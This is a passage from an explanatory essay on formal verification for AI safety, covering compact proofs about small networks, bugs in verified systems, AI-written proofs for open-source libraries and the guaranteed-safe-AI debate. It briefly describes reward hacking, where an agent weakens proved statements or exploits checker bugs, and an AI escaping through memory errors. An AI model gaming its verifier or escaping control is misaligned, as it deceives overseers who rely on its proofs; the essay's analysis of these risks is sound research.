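The right answer then always leads by at least 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points. To prove the first fact, it is enough to check every combination of the largest number, the runner-up and the last number in the list, assuming that the remaining numbers are as distracting as possible. The last number matters because it determines how attention is distributed. There are at most 64³ combinations, or about 262,000. If the 90 per cent figure fails for some of them, the proof can still guarantee a lower accuracy by counting the lists they cover as errors.

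*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A wrong explanation can weaken the bound or lengthen the proof, but it cannot produce a false guarantee, because the verifier checks everything against the weights.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points, with lists of four different lengths. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave tighter bounds. The tightness of a bound can therefore be used to test an explanation, which is useful because researchers in this field often judge explanations by how convincing they look.

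The main obstacle is *compounding structureless errors*. Real weights consist of a pattern that people understand plus small deviations with no known pattern. A short proof can't cover each deviation separately, so it has to allow for the worst case in all of them. In the example above, if the deviations in two parts of the network could each reduce the lead by 3 points, the guaranteed lead falls from 7 points to 1. With a third such part it falls to −2, and the proof fails even if the deviations actually cancel out. Larger networks have many more parts whose deviations can add up in this way.

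Wu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to other small networks, which had one hidden layer and had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, an example of a mathematical group. They proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Gross and colleagues had suggested relaxing the worst-case assumption and accepting estimates of typical errors. This might help with larger networks, but the result would no longer be a proof.

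### What a proof about a goal would need

A guarantee of accuracy covers only a network's outputs, and a lookup table that gave the same answers would be just as accurate. But no short proof of this kind would work for the table, because it has no attention step to reason about. The intermediate facts in a compact proof, such as the 90 per cent share of attention, are themselves guarantees about the network's internals. They are the closest results so far to the premise missing from a proof about goals.

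For CoinRun, one could try to prove that the coin's position does not affect the agent's actions over some range of levels. That would rule out the coin as its goal on those levels. Identifying the goal would require proving that some internal quantity tracks the goal and that the agent's actions follow this quantity, including on levels unlike those in training. Theorems showing that capable agents contain world models don't help much here, because an agent can use the same model to pursue any goal.

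Language models are also hard to verify because nobody has an exact definition of "what the user wants", or even of "what the grader rewards" across all the situations a model might meet. "The largest number in the list" does have an exact definition, so a verifier can compare the network's answer with the right one. Fable 5's probes rely on examples that people have sorted into more and less exploitable tasks. The results show how the model represents those examples, but they don't bound how the probes would behave in other situations.

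No internal measurement of a frontier model seems to provide a guarantee of this kind yet. Anthropic's steering experiment shows that a representation of the grader influenced Fable 5 in the tested episodes. A proof would have to bound that influence in every situation the specification covers. The compact proofs so far are about networks that find the largest of a few numbers or multiply elements of a small group.

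## The record of verified systems and the dispute over guaranteed safe AI

People have proved theorems about ordinary software much larger than the networks with compact proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that it behaves exactly as specified for every input. Researchers' searches for bugs in other systems with machine-checked proofs show how such guarantees hold up in practice.

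### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data, so the others can carry on if one crashes. The difficult part is the *protocol*, the rules that keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late, twice or not at all.

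They read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk
- 3 in the verification tools
- 2 in the specifications

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although they spent more than eight months searching and looked for such bugs specifically. In four widely used systems without proofs, a sample of one year's bug reports included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked very well for the protocols they covered.

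Most of the bugs in the shim layer arose because the proofs, though valid, relied on false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request arrived. It also cleared its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can drop or duplicate messages, and a duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one.

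One crash occurred in code generated from a verified program whose proof did not cover memory use. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of memory while listing the requests the first had missed.

The specification bug in IronFleet led two groups of experts to disagree about what the specification should say, even though it concerned linearizability, a standard property that computer scientists had studied for decades. Clients often resend a request when they get no answer. IronFleet included code to ignore the duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. For a bank, that could mean taking the same payment twice. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that they didn't understand linearizability to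 include ignoring duplicates.

The worst tool bug was in a program that read the verifier's output. If the verifier's prover crashed, this program failed to detect the error message and reported success, so any code would pass, even code that asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with the wrong libraries. A verifier can therefore become unsound without any mistake in its logic.

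Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record of the verified parts to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools, whereas one mistake is enough in the shim layer. This suggests a risk in letting a single AI write the code, specification and proof, since one misunderstanding could produce both mistakes.

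More recent cases follow a similar pattern. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests on a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. The tests found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof relied on that software working correctly. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. It concluded that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts, but it also listed known limitations and gaps that people found only later.

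### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs like these were impractical for most projects. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would change this, because a proof checker rejects bad proofs and a language model can try again. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with the company Theorem that largely confirmed the forecast. In that project, Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

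The project started from tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for crashes by running libraries on enormous numbers of partly random inputs, a technique called *fuzzing*. Each test uses a *harness*, a short program that passes the input to some of the library's functions. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

1. Compile the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor.
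2. State that this program behaves properly on every allowed input, not just on those that somebody tries.
3. Have Claude write a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, whose small core checks every step.

"Behaves properly" means that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (an internal check written by the programmers). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope as 239 harnesses and inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of RISC-V and Linux. The proof attempts also revealed hundreds of bugs, including some that occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes and that fuzzing is unlikely to find.

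OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

The clearest saving in verification has been in people's time. In February 2026, Theorem reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and verified the translation. This took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The estimate is the company's own and leaves out the cost of computing, but even if it is ten times too high, the saving in human time is large.

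### Choosing the property and the model

The proofs for the 123 libraries do not establish that the libraries are free of bugs, since a library that always returned a wrong answer without crashing could pass. According to OpenNET, the project also proved a stronger property for the zlib code in Linux, which is that it conforms to the published standard for its data format. This proof was possible because a written standard already existed.

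A proof based on a harness also covers only one way of using the library. If the harness opens an image, reads it and closes it, the theorem doesn't apply to a program that closes the image and then tries to read it again. *Pre-QED* shows that a library can have such a proof and still contain bugs. It offers new harnesses, meant to model every legal use, for 29 libraries and invites others to prove them. Deciding which uses are legal is a separate task that the old harnesses didn't require.

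The RISC-V proofs rely on a model of the processor, but most of the computers that run these libraries do not have RISC-V processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that the x86 instruction set is harder to model but much more widely used. The RISC-V proofs don't carry over automatically, because compiling a library for x86 produces a different program, and the compiler may introduce bugs. Leip reports what Zellic and V12 believe is the first published machine-checked proof that covers an x86 program on Linux from start to finish.

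*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proves several security properties of the core library of the messaging app Signal. One is *forward secrecy*, which means roughly that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without human help, but a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the desired properties, and the checker can't confirm that these descriptions are correct. The project also had an advantage that few others share, because cryptographers have worked for decades on exact definitions of secrecy.

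AI is much less reliable at writing models and specifications, where no checker catches its mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, collect several examples from academic research. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a distributed database, and Claude nearly reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced etcd's underlying algorithm. The formal model passed every automatic check but had little to do with the actual program. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the real code.

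In another example, the researchers gave an AI translator the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator's formal version required x to be a natural number. No natural-number power of 3 equals 5, so the assumption is impossible, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. A proof checker would therefore accept a proof that 3^(x+2) = 51. In a different study, 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original mathematics.

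Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved instead of finding the bug. This is another case of reward hacking, where the proxy is whether the checker accepts the proof.

The checker can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, which has two ways of evaluating an expression. For one piece of text, the ordinary method gave an empty string and the faster one did not. This contradiction allowed a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed one part of the problem within about three hours and the rest within five days. A bug like this rarely matters to a person writing an honest proof, but an AI that tries thousands of approaches may come across it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that people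 now consider this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs.

Keles wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they verified. He also thinks correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple and well-defined job, and a user interface to the seat, for which no formula exists. If the comparison extends to AI agents, "pursues goals people endorse" is more like the seat, because it too lacks a formula.

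### What guaranteed safe AI would guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this general form for AI systems that act in the physical world. Their framework grades the world model and the verifier as well as the specification. World models range from none, to trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that people have fully audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Verification ranges from no checks, through testing, to formal proof.

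Separate scales are useful because progress on them has been very uneven. The proofs for the 123 libraries would rank near the top for verification, but their specification is narrow and their world model covers nothing outside the computer. A self-driving car might have a much richer world model but be supported only by test results, not proofs.

None of the three parts has to describe the agent's values. The world model describes the agent's surroundings, the specification describes what people want, and the verifier compares the agent's behaviour with the specification. This omission is deliberate and is the framework's main attraction, because people could ignore the agent's motives if the guarantee had no gaps.

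Real guarantees have gaps, however, and the agent's motives affect how much a gap matters. In Verdi, a client could make the server run extra commands by putting a line break in the right place in a request. An honest user might never do this by accident, but an attacker would soon try it. Errors in a world model give an AI agent the same kind of opening that the mislabelled frauds gave the profit-seeking agent. So a guarantee with gaps is worth more if the agent has good values, but it provides no evidence that the agent has them.

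Tegmark and Omohundro made a stronger claim in 2023, arguing that advanced AI would soon make it feasible to build powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements, and that this is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AI. Their forecast about proofs now looks good, at least for software. The claim that there is no other path is harder to assess, because it is close to true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. But people want a guarantee about the deployed system, and a proof about that system also depends on assumptions that somebody has to test, as Fonseca and colleagues conclude. For deployed systems, then, proof differs from other safety methods in degree.

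### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The best-known criticism of the framework concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson compares the proposal with the simulations structural engineers use to estimate what a bridge can withstand. Guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond such methods, because it adds a formal specification and its proponents hope for very strong proofs. Dickson expects guarantees for AI in the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. He also thinks most threats people fear are too complex to model and their starting conditions too hard to measure. For instance, a proof that a newly designed molecule could not harm anyone would require an accurate model of the human body.

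Bridges built from approximate models mostly stay up because engineers know roughly how large the errors are and can add a safety margin, and because traffic isn't deliberately directed at a bridge's weakest point. Approximate guarantees may not be good enough for AI, where these conditions may not hold.

Replying to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees that it is worth understanding why so few people have adopted formal methods. But he argues that both the need for these methods and the technology are changing quickly, as adversaries become more powerful and AI gets better at mathematics. He also concedes that the transition to provably safe systems will be very challenging and "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

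Events have supported him on the technology. However, both AI-written projects concern processors and programs, which people built to follow written rules. The human body has no such written rules to copy into a proof assistant, and better theorem proving doesn't supply them. AI may also help build scientific models, but a proof checker can't establish whether those models are true, so someone would have to test them against the real world.

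In another discussion, Omohundro has proposed dealing with complexity by modeling a system at several levels. In one of his examples, an extortionist could take control of many self-driving cars and use them to block roads. He therefore wants formal models of each level and a proof that the whole system meets overall safety criteria, and he thinks manufacturers should publish machine-checkable certificates.

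The example is a good argument for adding levels, because a proof that each car never hits anything would still hold if 500 cars were parked across a junction. It also shows why the list of levels is hard to finish, since someone must first think of each problem, as with the blocked road. Each new level also needs its own model. A model of traffic has to predict what drivers do, and a model of extortion has to predict what criminals and city governments do. The assumptions become less certain with each added level, and most of the feared harms from AI would occur at these later levels.

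A narrower project avoids much of this difficulty. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study of whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on. That infrastructure is largely ordinary software, so proofs like those for the 123 libraries apply to it directly. They could stop an AI agent from escaping through a memory error, whatever its goals, but they wouldn't restrict what it does through channels its operators have opened, such as email.

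### ARIA's programme

The largest public test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a British research programme led by David Dalrymple, first author of the framework paper. Its funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to back ambitious, risky research. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) gives the programme's background. Its reading list includes work on checking probabilistic systems and the neural-network verification competition, as well as warnings about AI risk.

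The programme's first thesis, also from 2024, proposed building a *gatekeeper*, an AI-assisted system that lets another AI act only with a proof of safety. Mathematicians would develop a common language for world models and specifications, machine-learning researchers would produce AI to help write the models and proofs, and other teams would try the results in real industries.

ARIA redirected the programme in November 2025 and issued a new thesis in May 2026. The change is weak evidence about whether the original plan could have worked, because funders also abandon projects that someone else is about to complete. It also came in the second year, before the plan could have been fully tested.

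The proofs of late 2026 are better evidence, but only about part of the plan. Anthropic and Google DeepMind showed that AI can write very long proofs about real software. Neither project needed a model of a power grid, a factory or a population, so neither tested the part of the plan that Dickson doubts. More money for theorem proving won't necessarily lead to such a test. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warned that venture capital for formal methods doesn't produce AI security by default, and that people would have to apply the new tools to real AI safety problems. It mentioned one company that only wanted to solve mathematics problems.
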